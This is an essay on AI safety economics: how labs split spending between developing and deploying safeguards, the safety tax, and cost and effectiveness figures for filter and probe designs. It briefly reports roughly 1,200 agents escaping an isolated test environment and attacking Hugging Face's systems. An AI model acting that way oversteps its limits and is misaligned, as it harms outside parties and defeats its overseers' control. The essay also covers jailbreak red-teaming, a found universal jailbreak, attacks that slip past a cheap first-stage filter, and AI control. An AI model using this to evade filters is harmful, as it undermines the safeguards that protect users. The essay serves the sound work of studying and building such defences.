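# Dividing AI safety funding between developing methods and deploying them

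## What it takes to make a safety method, install it and keep it working

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Much of it depends on safety methods, which are techniques that make an AI system less likely to cause harm, such as a training procedure, a filter, a test or a monitor. These methods take money, staff and compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models). Production spending covers inventing, testing and improving methods, while deployment spending covers putting them into real systems and keeping them there. Anyone with a fixed safety budget has to choose between the two, for example between researching a better filter and using the existing one more widely and maintaining it better.

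Deployment spending covers integration, running and upkeep. Integration means fitting a method into a system, which has to be done once for each system. Running a method takes extra compute and causes delay, and a filter also wrongly refuses some harmless requests. All of these effects grow with traffic. Upkeep means retraining, retesting and repairing the method as models, users and attackers change. A service with few users and a fast-changing model can therefore spend little on running a filter and a great deal on keeping it accurate.

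### Who controls which costs

A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) has the widest choice because it controls the training, the software that serves the model to users, and the release date. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a single team that writes the usage policy, advises the people who train the model, tests each model before release, runs filters on live traffic and investigates misuse. The team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. A frontier lab can decide internally to shift people and chips between research and maintenance.

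A deployer, a firm that builds a product on a lab's model, usually cannot retrain the model or look inside it, but it can control how people use its product. Anthropic advises deployers to require sign-up, restrict users to a limited set of prompts where the product allows it, and turn on additional filters. It also advises them to warn, throttle or suspend repeat offenders.

Deployers that download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) have more control over it but also more of the work to do. Fixes are also less certain to reach them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that the host of a closed model can send a fix to every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone installs it.

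A lab and a deployer can also share the cost of one method, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes. The lab had begun to keep customers' data for 30 days, because the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts and is hard to detect one conversation at a time. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found that difficult to accept. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic runs the automated detection free of charge. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, where the cloud provider bills them for storage and transfers, and their own staff review whatever the system flags. The cost of one monitor is then split among the lab's computing budget, the customer's cloud bill and the customer's security payroll, and no single set of accounts shows the total.

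An outside funder, such as a foundation or a government agency, can pay for research, independent tests or tools that many developers share. It does not run a system that serves users, so it cannot install a filter in a lab's product or decide when the lab retrains the filter.

### A filter from idea to retirement

The work behind these costs is easiest to see in an ordinary method, such as a filter that checks each chatbot request and stops the harmful ones.

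The idea stage mostly takes skilled staff time, because someone has to write down what counts as harmful. Anthropic asks outside specialists in terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health to look for weak points in its policies, and uses the results in training and detection.

The next step is to run experiments, which take researchers' time and compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares the main designs in its report on safeguards for frontier models. The simplest is a general language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. It is quick to set up, but every request adds compute and delay. A classifier, which is a separate model trained to flag harmful text, takes longer to build but usually costs less to run. A probe is a very small classifier that takes the main model's internal activity as input. It adds almost no delay, but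 developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the main model. The choice of design therefore affects how a lab divides its spending between research, running costs and upkeep.

A promising design then becomes a prototype. Internal staff, hired specialists and members of the public who are rewarded for reporting flaws try to break the filter, and the developers repair what they can. The costs here are salaries, fees and more compute. Everything up to this point counts as production spending.

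Engineers begin integration by connecting the filter to the serving system. They have to decide what happens when the filter flags something. The system might block the answer, add a cautionary instruction to the model, or restrict the account. They also have to make this work at full scale. Anthropic's classifiers must handle trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) while limiting both compute and mistaken enforcement, which the company considers both a research and an engineering task.

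Developers discover some of the work only shortly before launch. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets its model operate a computer, staff concluded that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, so before releasing it they built new detection methods and a way to disable it for suspect accounts. Such work can take time as well as money. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. A safety budget can easily leave out the revenue and usefulness lost while a model is held back.

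A filter usually gives each request a score, and staff choose the threshold above which a request counts as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harm but also obstructs more innocent users. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests a day and its filter flags 1% of them. If a person spent two minutes on each of these 10,000 false alarms, the service would need more than 40 full-time reviewers for them alone. Workloads like this are why services let software handle most flags and keep people for the doubtful ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes human review as valuable in ambiguous cases, but slow, hard to scale and awkward for privacy. Reviewers are also fallible because, as Bengio and colleagues note, people tend to trust an automated system more than it deserves.

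Reviewers also do quality control on the filter. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement of the company's practice, mentions that staff continually refine thresholds and that the classifiers are regularly audited.

Later, the lab replaces the model that the probe was trained on. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on public language models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then swapped in an updated version of the model without adjusting the probe or threshold. In a first group of nine comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight. In a second group of nine, it doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would increase the 10,000 daily false alarms above to about 150,000.

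Developers would have missed this if they had checked only how reliably the filter ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, as they often do. On a scale from 0 to 1, that measure changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the eighteen comparisons, because the filter still put requests in nearly the right order and only the threshold was in the wrong place.

Shire and Kim repaired the filter by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and setting a new threshold. This required no fresh labelling by people, and the false-alarm rate returned to its target in all nine cases of the first group. However, the stored prompts need protection. When the researchers planted harmful prompts as 1% of a reference set of 1,000, the reset filter caught fewer than 2% of harmful requests. The results come from simple probes on public models, and the two groups differ too much to give a general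 rate of failure. The results do show that upkeep can cost little once someone knows it is due, though finding that out may be the expensive part.

A filter needs upkeep even when the model stays the same, because attackers keep finding new ways around it. Anthropic regularly updates its usage policy and detection methods after release. Operators of other machine-learning systems face similar decisions. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) presents a framework for these decisions that assigns separate costs to retraining a system, calling in staff and returning to an earlier version. For a request filter, retraining would take compute and engineers' time, calling in staff would take reviewers' time, and returning to an earlier version would mean relying for a while on an older and perhaps weaker safeguard.

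Eventually the lab replaces the filter with a better one or withdraws the model. Retiring a filter also takes some engineering, because developers usually stack several safeguards and have to test the others again without it. Part of the original investment remains useful, since developers can reuse the written policy, the labelled examples and the record of past attacks in the successor.

### Why small developers pay more per request

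Research can serve everyone who uses its result, but each developer has to install the result again. The burden of doing so depends heavily on size. If a developer pays *I* to integrate a filter, *u* a year for upkeep and *r* for each request, and handles *q* requests a year for *T* years, then

cost per request = *r* + *u*/*q* + *I*/(*qT*).

Integration and upkeep cost less per request as traffic grows. For illustration, if integration cost $300,000 spread over three years and upkeep cost $100,000 a year, a firm with 10 million requests a year would pay 2 cents per request on top of running costs, and a firm with 10 billion would pay 0.002 cents. The real gap would be narrower because a large system costs more to fit out than a small one, but the larger firm's integration and upkeep would have to cost a thousand times as much to close it.

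The best account of what makes *I* large comes from the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports the conclusions of the more than 45 participants. They found that the supply of safety tools was new and growing fast, with much duplication and few common standards. Tools often failed to work together, which made development slower and more expensive. Developers who use open models had the most trouble with this, because most closed models come with some filters built in.

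A survey of about twenty filters shows how much they differ. Meta's Llama Guard 3 sorts harmful content into thirteen categories, while Google's ShieldGemma covers four. Some filters return a label and others return text. One accepts 512 tokens at a time, and others accept 128,000. A developer who replaces one filter with another may therefore have to rewrite the policy, the connecting software and the tests. Without a shared list of harms, anyone who combines two training datasets also has to relabel them, which can be costly.

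Developers also have to find out whether a filter suits their product. François and colleagues name the lack of thorough guidance as a major hurdle to adoption. There is no open, standard way to evaluate filters, so developers run their own time-consuming tests. They have reason to test, because one widely available filter, Perspective API, appeared to block more content in German than in other languages. For defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), the participants judged most training-time methods to be closer to research artifacts than to finished tools. Someone still has to pay to turn these methods into products, and small firms are badly placed to do so.

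All of this evidence is testimony from practitioners, many of them committed to open AI, and they gave no dollar figures. The tools have also changed since. Still, an outside funder can help with the problem they describe, because a common format or a well-maintained shared tool lowers *I* for many developers at once. Columbia and Mozilla later launched ROOST, which builds and maintains open-source safety tools.

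### Spending that is hard to classify

ROOST also shows that production and deployment can be hard to tell apart. Writing an open-source testing tool looks like production because the tool is new, but if it mostly packages known attacks so that other firms can run them without hiring specialists, its whole value lies in making deployment cheaper. A foundation might record the grant as research while the firms that benefit record a saving on installation.

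Work on an evaluation suite, a fixed collection of tests for a model or filter, counts as production when it involves building the suite or using it to compare experimental methods, and as upkeep when it involves running the suite before every product release. Filters can also serve both purposes. François and colleagues describe developers using them "online" to screen live traffic and "offline" to clean training data or assemble new tests, sometimes with a small, fast model online and a larger, slower one offline.

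Research that only makes a filter cheaper to run is also hard to classify. HarmAug, one of the tools in the Convening's survey, compresses large safety classifiers into a much smaller model but offers no new kind of protection. It counts as production under the definitions above because it improves a method, yet anyone who funds it is trying to reduce running costs.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing one for a single release is part of that release's integration cost, but any reasoning and layout that can be reused for later models count as production. A safety case can also commit a company to future spending. The Frontier Model Forum cites a report of this type that Anthropic published on its Claude 4 safeguards. The report includes operating requirements that the company has to keep meeting for the safeguards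 to remain effective.

The sensible rule is to classify spending by what it pays for at the time, whatever the result. Published accounts rarely allow this, because organizations tend to record spending by team or by grant, and the same people often do both kinds of work. Imagine a lab with 100 safety staff, of whom 40 plainly do research, 35 plainly run and maintain safeguards, and 25 build test suites, cut the cost of filters and write safety cases. Depending on how the last group is classified, anywhere from 40% to 65% of the staff count as producing methods, so two labs doing the same work could report shares 25 percentage points apart.

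## The safety tax: paying it or lowering it

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra money, developer time or compute needed to make an AI system safe, or the performance lost in doing so (alignment means getting a system to behave as its makers intend). The entry on the subject at LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system works as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With a total tax, making the system safe destroys all its usefulness, and developers have to choose between an unsafe system and none. The real tax is probably somewhere in between.

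In a 2020 talk, alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the safety tax. As the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarizes them, one is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it through research, by favoring algorithms that are already easier to align or making existing algorithms easier to align.

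Lowering the safety tax is production spending, while paying it is mostly deployment spending. But an outsider who wants a lab to pay the tax spends money on arguments and organizing, and the lab then spends its own money on the safeguard.

Suppose five developers would give up to 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of a product's value for safety, and a safeguard costs 7%. Two of them install it. Four would install it if research cut the cost to 3%, or if campaigners raised every developer's tolerance by 4 percentage points. The research helps with only one safeguard, but it also saves the original two adopters 4 points each, which they can spend on more safety or keep. The higher tolerance, while it lasts, also applies to every other safeguard the developers consider.

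### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI at the time, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. The first version of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training data back in removed most of the loss. Leike proposes measuring this tax by the extra compute needed to bring the aligned model up to the unaligned model's performance. If a lab always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%, and because this is a running cost, it counts as deployment spending.

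A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, including researchers' time, compute and pay for the people who rate its answers. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT's development tax was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. He thought most of it did not depend on model size, so the same work would be a smaller share of a larger model's cost. The tax includes both production spending, to invent the training procedure and write its code, and integration spending, on the compute to apply it to a particular model.

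A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a newly trained model into a sufficiently aligned one. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. Leike estimated that the company could later produce a good model within three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. The delay is part of deployment because it holds up a particular release, but earlier spending on developing methods shortened it. Leike also warned that perfecting the current procedure would not help align future models faster if they need different techniques.

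Labs still lose time to safety work. In November 2026, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay falls outside Leike's definition because it came before training, but its commercial effect is of the same kind. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to treat the delay as a disaster, though a single day's price change can have many causes.

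Leike expected customers to be less forgiving of a performance tax. They can easily switch between API models, so he thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose restrictions blocked some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely, although Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways.

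### How far research has lowered the performance tax

The performance tax is the easiest of the three to measure. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied public reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Its main test model averaged 63.4% on three sets of hard science and mathematics questions, but gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful requests. Training the model on 1,000 examples of safe behavior with long reasoning reduced harmful answers to 30.8% and accuracy to 56.3%. Training it instead on 1,000 short, direct refusals reduced harmful answers to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%.

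The training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, but it lowered accuracy by up to 31 percentage points. A lab that looked only at the computing expense would have thought the method nearly free and overlooked this loss to its users.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that safety training damages reasoning because the examples were written by other models or people. They had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them, and kept the original wherever the rewriting failed. Ordinary training with direct refusals cut a smaller model's reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the rewritten examples cut it only to 48.7%, avoiding about three quarters of the loss. The share of safe answers was slightly lower, at 96.3% instead of 99.5%. With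 another set of examples, rewriting raised accuracy by only 3.4 points.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training procedure itself. They define the tax as the drop in a model's average reasoning score, or zero if the score does not drop:

tax = max(0, score before safety training − score after it).

Each training step adjusts the model in some direction. Let *s* be the direction that improves safety and *r* the direction that improves reasoning. If their inner product *s·r* is negative, the safety step would harm reasoning, so Sun and colleagues replace *s* with

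*s′* = *s* − (*s·r* / ‖*r*‖²) *r*.

The correction removes the part of the safety step that points against reasoning. For small steps, the corrected direction does not harm reasoning. But when the two goals conflict strongly, the correction also removes much of the safety improvement, so the researchers choose reasoning examples that conflict with safety as little as possible. They tested the method on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and it improved safety without reducing general reasoning ability.

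The performance tax can therefore fall to zero, at least on the tests that researchers use, but the method is still complex to implement. It requires an extra round of preparatory training, careful data selection and a second language model that grades several aspects of each answer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts such complexity as part of the tax, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt methods that are easy to implement and do not harm performance. Its own method adds synthetic data to the first stage of a model's training and requires no new algorithm, so engineers can fit it into their existing process. The added data appears to have only a marginal effect on general abilities.

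### How the tax changes as a technology matures

These measurements describe particular models. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) considers how the tax on a dangerous technology might change as the technology becomes more powerful. He begins by plotting the amount of safety needed against capability.

For some problems the curve rises until someone finds a solution and then levels off. Once builders had fire-resistant materials, for example, they could use them even in buildings much larger than anyone had first planned. For other problems the curve keeps rising. Computer security needs continuing work because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. Most problems combine both patterns. Error-correcting codes solve the problem of noisy signals but always reduce efficiency a little, and many individual security flaws can be fixed permanently.

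Cotton-Barratt then measures both axes in the same units, such as dollars or researcher-months. The tax is the required investment in safety divided by the investment in capability. If developers have invested $10 billion in capability and need to have invested $1 billion in safety, the tax is 10%. Plotting this ratio against capability gives the safety tax function.

He expects the typical curve to start low, climb to a peak and settle at a long-run level. A weak technology needs little protection. Once a technology is mature, nothing important is left to discover about its safety, and developers pay only to keep applying what they know. In between, they have to pay for unfinished research as well as safeguards.

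He guesses the height of the peak matters most for whether people can pay. A peak of 0.1% would be fairly easy to manage, but safety spending of a thousand times capability spending would take extraordinary coordination. A sudden peak is also harder to meet than a gradual one, because after a jump in capability almost all new work may have to go into safety for a while. The long-run level matters too, because over a longer period competition has more time to weaken good intentions.

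Since no technology is perfectly safe, Cotton-Barratt also draws separate curves for different levels of risk. These curves are far apart when people do not know how hard the safety problem is, which he thinks may be true of AI. The same spending could then leave either a small risk or a large one.

*Safety tax functions* acknowledges in a footnote that its totals combine upfront research with implementation costs, and that the curve depends on how much of each people do. It sets this aside because the two are probably linked in practice. But anyone dividing a safety budget between them needs to consider them separately. For example, two technologies might each need $1 billion of safety spending on top of $10 billion of capability spending, a tax of 10%. One needs $900 million of research and $100 million of installation, and the other needs the reverse. If the research is public, a second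 developer of the same size would face a tax of only 1% on the research-heavy technology and 9% on the installation-heavy one. If installation costs doubled, the original developer's tax would rise to 11% and 19% respectively. Someone who knew only the curve could work out how much money to raise, but not how to divide it between research and installation.

Leike draws a similar distinction for the case where AI systems do the alignment research. If every new generation of models needs new alignment work costing 1% of its development budget, a 1,000% tax on that work raises its cost to 11%. Developers could afford this as long as the tax did not keep growing with each generation. If the research instead led to a permanent solution, they would only have to raise enough money in time to cover the total cost. Leike thinks that even a tax of ten or a hundred times might be acceptable for AI systems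 that do research, since they do not have to compete for customers.

### Better technology or a larger safety budget

Buck Shlegeris's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, published in 2026 by the safety research group Redwood Research, describes how developers trade usefulness for safety. Each developer has a safety budget, which is the limited amount of usefulness it is willing to give up for safety. Better safety technology provides more safety for each unit of usefulness lost. A developer with a larger budget gives up more units, at the extreme by not deploying an AI model at all.

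Giving up more usefulness for safety and developing better safety technology reinforce each other. If a developer gives up 4% of a system's usefulness and each 1% prevents 10 accidents a year, it prevents 40. Technology that prevents 15 accidents for each 1% would raise this to 60, and so would giving up 6% with the existing technology. Doing both would prevent 90, which is 10 more than adding the two separate gains would give. Real gains would probably be smaller, because a sensible developer adopts the most effective safeguards first.

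Shlegeris describes two settings in which this model works. One is a rushed but reasonable developer, who shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is under pressure, perhaps from a less careful competitor a year behind. The developer might measure usefulness by speed and accept a safeguard that slows all its work by 20% if it reduces risk enough. It chooses whatever reduces risk most for the usefulness lost, so methods that sacrifice less usefulness lead directly to more safety. Persuasion adds little because the developer already cares about the risk, but it can sacrifice more usefulness for safety if it has more room to do so. Shlegeris points out that even capabilities research could therefore let it sacrifice more, though the effect is weaker than it seems because competitors soon learn of such advances.

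In the other setting, which he calls limited political will, the developer cares less about the risk than the advocate does, but the advocate has some influence. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit. The most efficient bargain is for the developer to accept safety measures up to a certain total cost and let the employees choose them. They will choose the measures they think reduce risk most for that cost, and because they work there, they can check that the company carries them out. Convincing evidence of danger can also increase the budget.

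Shlegeris himself objects that pressure often comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company then has reason to adopt whatever satisfies them most cheaply. Outside assessors have to focus on risks they can explain to their audience, and lawmakers have to choose measures in advance that can be verified and that survive lobbying. A legal limit on total risk would avoid this, because companies could find the cheapest way to meet it. But Shlegeris expects the real risks to be so high that regulators would never knowingly permit them, so he would distrust any assessment that found a company within the limit. He thinks these inefficient cases may matter more than the efficient ones.

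This weakens the case for research that only makes a method cheaper, since companies may still choose a method that is easier to explain over one that is effective and cheap. Shlegeris recommends judging proposals by how feasible it is to get companies to adopt them, with cost as only one factor. He also favors methods that outsiders can test and that still work when a company implements them half-heartedly. This is one reason he is interested in AI control, which aims to prevent an AI system from doing serious damage even if it tries to.

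A developer can also use better safety technology to take more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a model by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues in which firms trade safety against performance. When safety becomes easier to achieve, each firm can build a more powerful system at the same risk, and competition pushes it to do so. This can cancel out the whole safety benefit, unless firms are already building the most powerful systems they can. Small safety improvements therefore help most when firms are careless. If firms already hold back somewhat for safety, only large improvements are sure to help. The model leaves out the possibility that safer methods encourage researchers to invent more powerful systems, which would bring back some of the risk.

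Competition also affects firms' willingness to pay the safety tax. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each firm spends a smaller share of its resources on safety as more firms join the race. In the model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors slow down too. Amodei describes a practical version of this, in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His account is weak evidence because his company benefits from this reputation, but it suggests that one firm's spending on safety can make others willing to spend more.

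Firms could also agree to slow down together, as in Christiano's idea of coordination, but the law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that US antitrust law could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Getting developers to pay the safety tax may therefore require legal work and government help, neither of which appears in most safety budgets.

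### Charging a high tax on a few tasks

Most of these arguments assume that the tax falls on everything a system does. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, proposes to use expensive protection only where a mistake could be catastrophic. If a share *p* of tasks gets treatment that makes each of them cost *m* times as much, then

increase in total cost = *p* × (*m* − 1).

If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much, the total cost rises by 9% (0.01 × 9). If every task did, it would rise by 900%. Gooen gives the example of a hundredfold cost on 0.1% of tasks, which adds about 10%. If he is right, researchers should not reject a method just because it would be far too expensive for ordinary use. The extra money could pay for several checks on each action, or for a separate model that developers have tested much more thoroughly.

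The calculation assumes all tasks cost about the same before protection. Dangerous tasks may be longer than average, since they could include running a large software project or training another AI system. If the 1% of tasks that need protection use 10% of the compute, total cost rises by 90%.

It also assumes that someone can recognize the dangerous tasks at no cost and without error. If the sorting system also flags 5% of the harmless tasks, almost 6% of all tasks get the expensive treatment, and the cost increase goes from 9% to about 54%. Missed tasks are a worse problem. If the system misses a fifth of the dangerous tasks, that fifth gets only ordinary protection, however good the expensive treatment is.

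Gooen suggests that some dangerous tasks are fairly obvious, such as developing a frontier model or moving a large company's database. Gooen also suggests that companies can redesign their work so that only a few tasks are dangerous, just as they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and have everyone else submit requests. Redesigning the work reduces the need to sort tasks, but every company would have to reorganize its own systems, and the 9% doesn't include that integration cost.

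Gooen accepts that risk might be spread too widely for this to work, though he does not expect it. Some evidence points that way, including the scattered misuse that Anthropic struggles to spot in any single conversation. Danger can also arise after a task has begun. Holland & Knight describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It would have been wrong to class that test as safe because it was isolated. A sorting system would therefore have to monitor every task as it runs, including those it first judged harmless, which would add to the cost of every task.

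## What filters and probes have cost to run

Gooen's idea is to protect a few dangerous tasks heavily and the rest lightly. AI companies already do something similar with the filters they run on users' requests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published designs for such filters, with figures for their cost and effectiveness.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one for users' prompts and one for the model's answers, that block help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Staff write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes training examples for each category, in several languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. When a new threat appears, staff can revise the list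 and generate new examples, which keeps maintenance costs low.

In tests of a prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets the model to answer every question on a forbidden list. None found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical.

The researchers then built a lighter version. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the share of harmless requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure is uncertain because the increase amounts to only 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled and was not statistically significant.

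Anthropic also let the public attack this version for a week. One participant found a universal jailbreak, and the company paid $55,000 in prizes to four winners.

### Reusing the model's own computation

A separate classifier has to process text that the main model is processing anyway. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested two ways to avoid this duplication. One was a probe. For the other, the researchers retrained only the model's last layer as a classifier and shared the earlier layers with the main model.

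The researchers trained the probe and the retrained layer on about 70,000 prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. The probe did about as well as a separate classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the main model, but needed almost no extra compute. The retrained layer did slightly better than a classifier that costs 25% as much as the main model. Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret, so the researchers gave only illustrative costs for their own methods, 0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer.

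They also tested two-stage systems, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious prompts to an expensive one. The cost is

total cost = *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂,

where *C*₁ is the cost of running the cheap classifier on all traffic, *C*₂ is what the expensive one would cost on all traffic, and *f* is the share of traffic passed on. The researchers calculated *f* from harmless prompts alone, because harmful ones are too rare to affect the bill. With a probe or a retrained layer as the first stage, the system cost less than a tenth as much as running the expensive classifier on everything, and accuracy barely fell.

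As in Gooen's scheme, anything the first check misses never reaches the stronger one, so an attacker only has to fool the weaker classifier. The 2025 tests could not measure how serious this is because they used prompts from testers who had been attacking other systems.

### How the 2026 system cut the cost

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to a system meant for real use. The older design judged prompts and answers separately, but some harmful exchanges are recognizable only when a classifier considers the two together. They therefore first built an "exchange classifier" that judges each answer together with its prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the older design, and testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt.

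They then reduced the cost in two steps, first by putting a smaller classifier in front of the large one and then by replacing the smaller classifier with a probe.

| System | Compute cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
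| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold cost reduction is for the final system relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Relative to the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold.

The two-stage formula explains most of it. In the system with two classifiers, the small one accounted for about 77% of the cost, or 21.4 of the 27.8 units. The other 6.4 units paid for running the large classifier on about 10% of traffic, so running it on everything would have cost about 64:

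21.4 + 0.10 × 64 = 27.8.

The probe costs almost nothing and passed on about 5.5% of traffic:

0 + 0.055 × 64 ≈ 3.5.

The first check had accounted for most of the spending, and the probe nearly eliminated that expense. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with public models. A probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

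Because the probe is so cheap to run, the filter's running cost depends almost entirely on the share of traffic the probe passes to the large classifier. If a model update doubled the number of flags the probe raised, as happened to many of the probes Shire and Kim tested, the filter's compute bill would double too. Users might not notice, because the large classifier would clear most of the extra flags.

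The probe also improved accuracy. It tends to make different mistakes from the large classifier, so the final system combines their scores for every exchange that reaches the second stage, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

Part of the 40-fold saving came from general progress in AI. The researchers attribute a threefold reduction to a newer model for the large classifier and the more efficient software that came with it. That leaves roughly a factor of 1.8 for the two-stage design and 8 for the probe. (The published figures are rounded and do not fit together exactly, since a threefold reduction would put the large classifier at 50 units instead of 64.)

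Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The earlier 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the same filter adds a smaller percentage when the main model uses more compute. They are consistent with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

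The final system's refusal rate was about a third lower than the older design's on production traffic. It was 0.05% in a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the filter processed real traffic without acting on it. The researchers measured 0.073% for the older design. On a service with a million requests a day, that would mean 500 refusals instead of 730. Anthropic describes the improvement as an 87% drop because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs just before it.

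The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the final system, and found one serious weakness. They would have found between three and four at the older design's rate. The result is encouraging, but one discovery is not enough to establish a rate, and the researchers changed the prizes and questions between some rounds.

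### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a company could double its running costs by checking every request with a language model as capable as the one it is protecting. They wanted probes that could detect when users asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult for any filter because harmful requests look much like legitimate security work, and somewhat like ordinary programming.

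Probes that worked on short prompts failed on long ones. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. If harmful tokens score 5, harmless ones score −1, and the probe flags any average above zero, it catches a 200-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens, which averages 2. It misses a 100,000-token prompt with the same 100 harmful tokens, which averages −0.99. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and on long test prompts the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks. An "attention probe", which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

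Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data cut this figure to 1.3%. But training then cost 22 times as much, because the model's internal activity on long prompts takes up so much memory. A lab would have to pay this cost again for each new model.

The researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores. Their chosen design takes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so a harmful passage counts for as much in a long prompt as in a short one. It missed 3% of the long attacks despite being trained only on shorter prompts. However, using the highest score gives a long prompt many chances to trigger a false alarm. The chosen design flagged a tolerable 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but one variant that relied on single tokens flagged 82%.

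The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. Their overall error was similar, at 2.6% for the chosen probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor. That average counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, which suits a commercial product but can obscure high miss rates on some attacks. When another model had rewritten the attacks to make them harder to recognize, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

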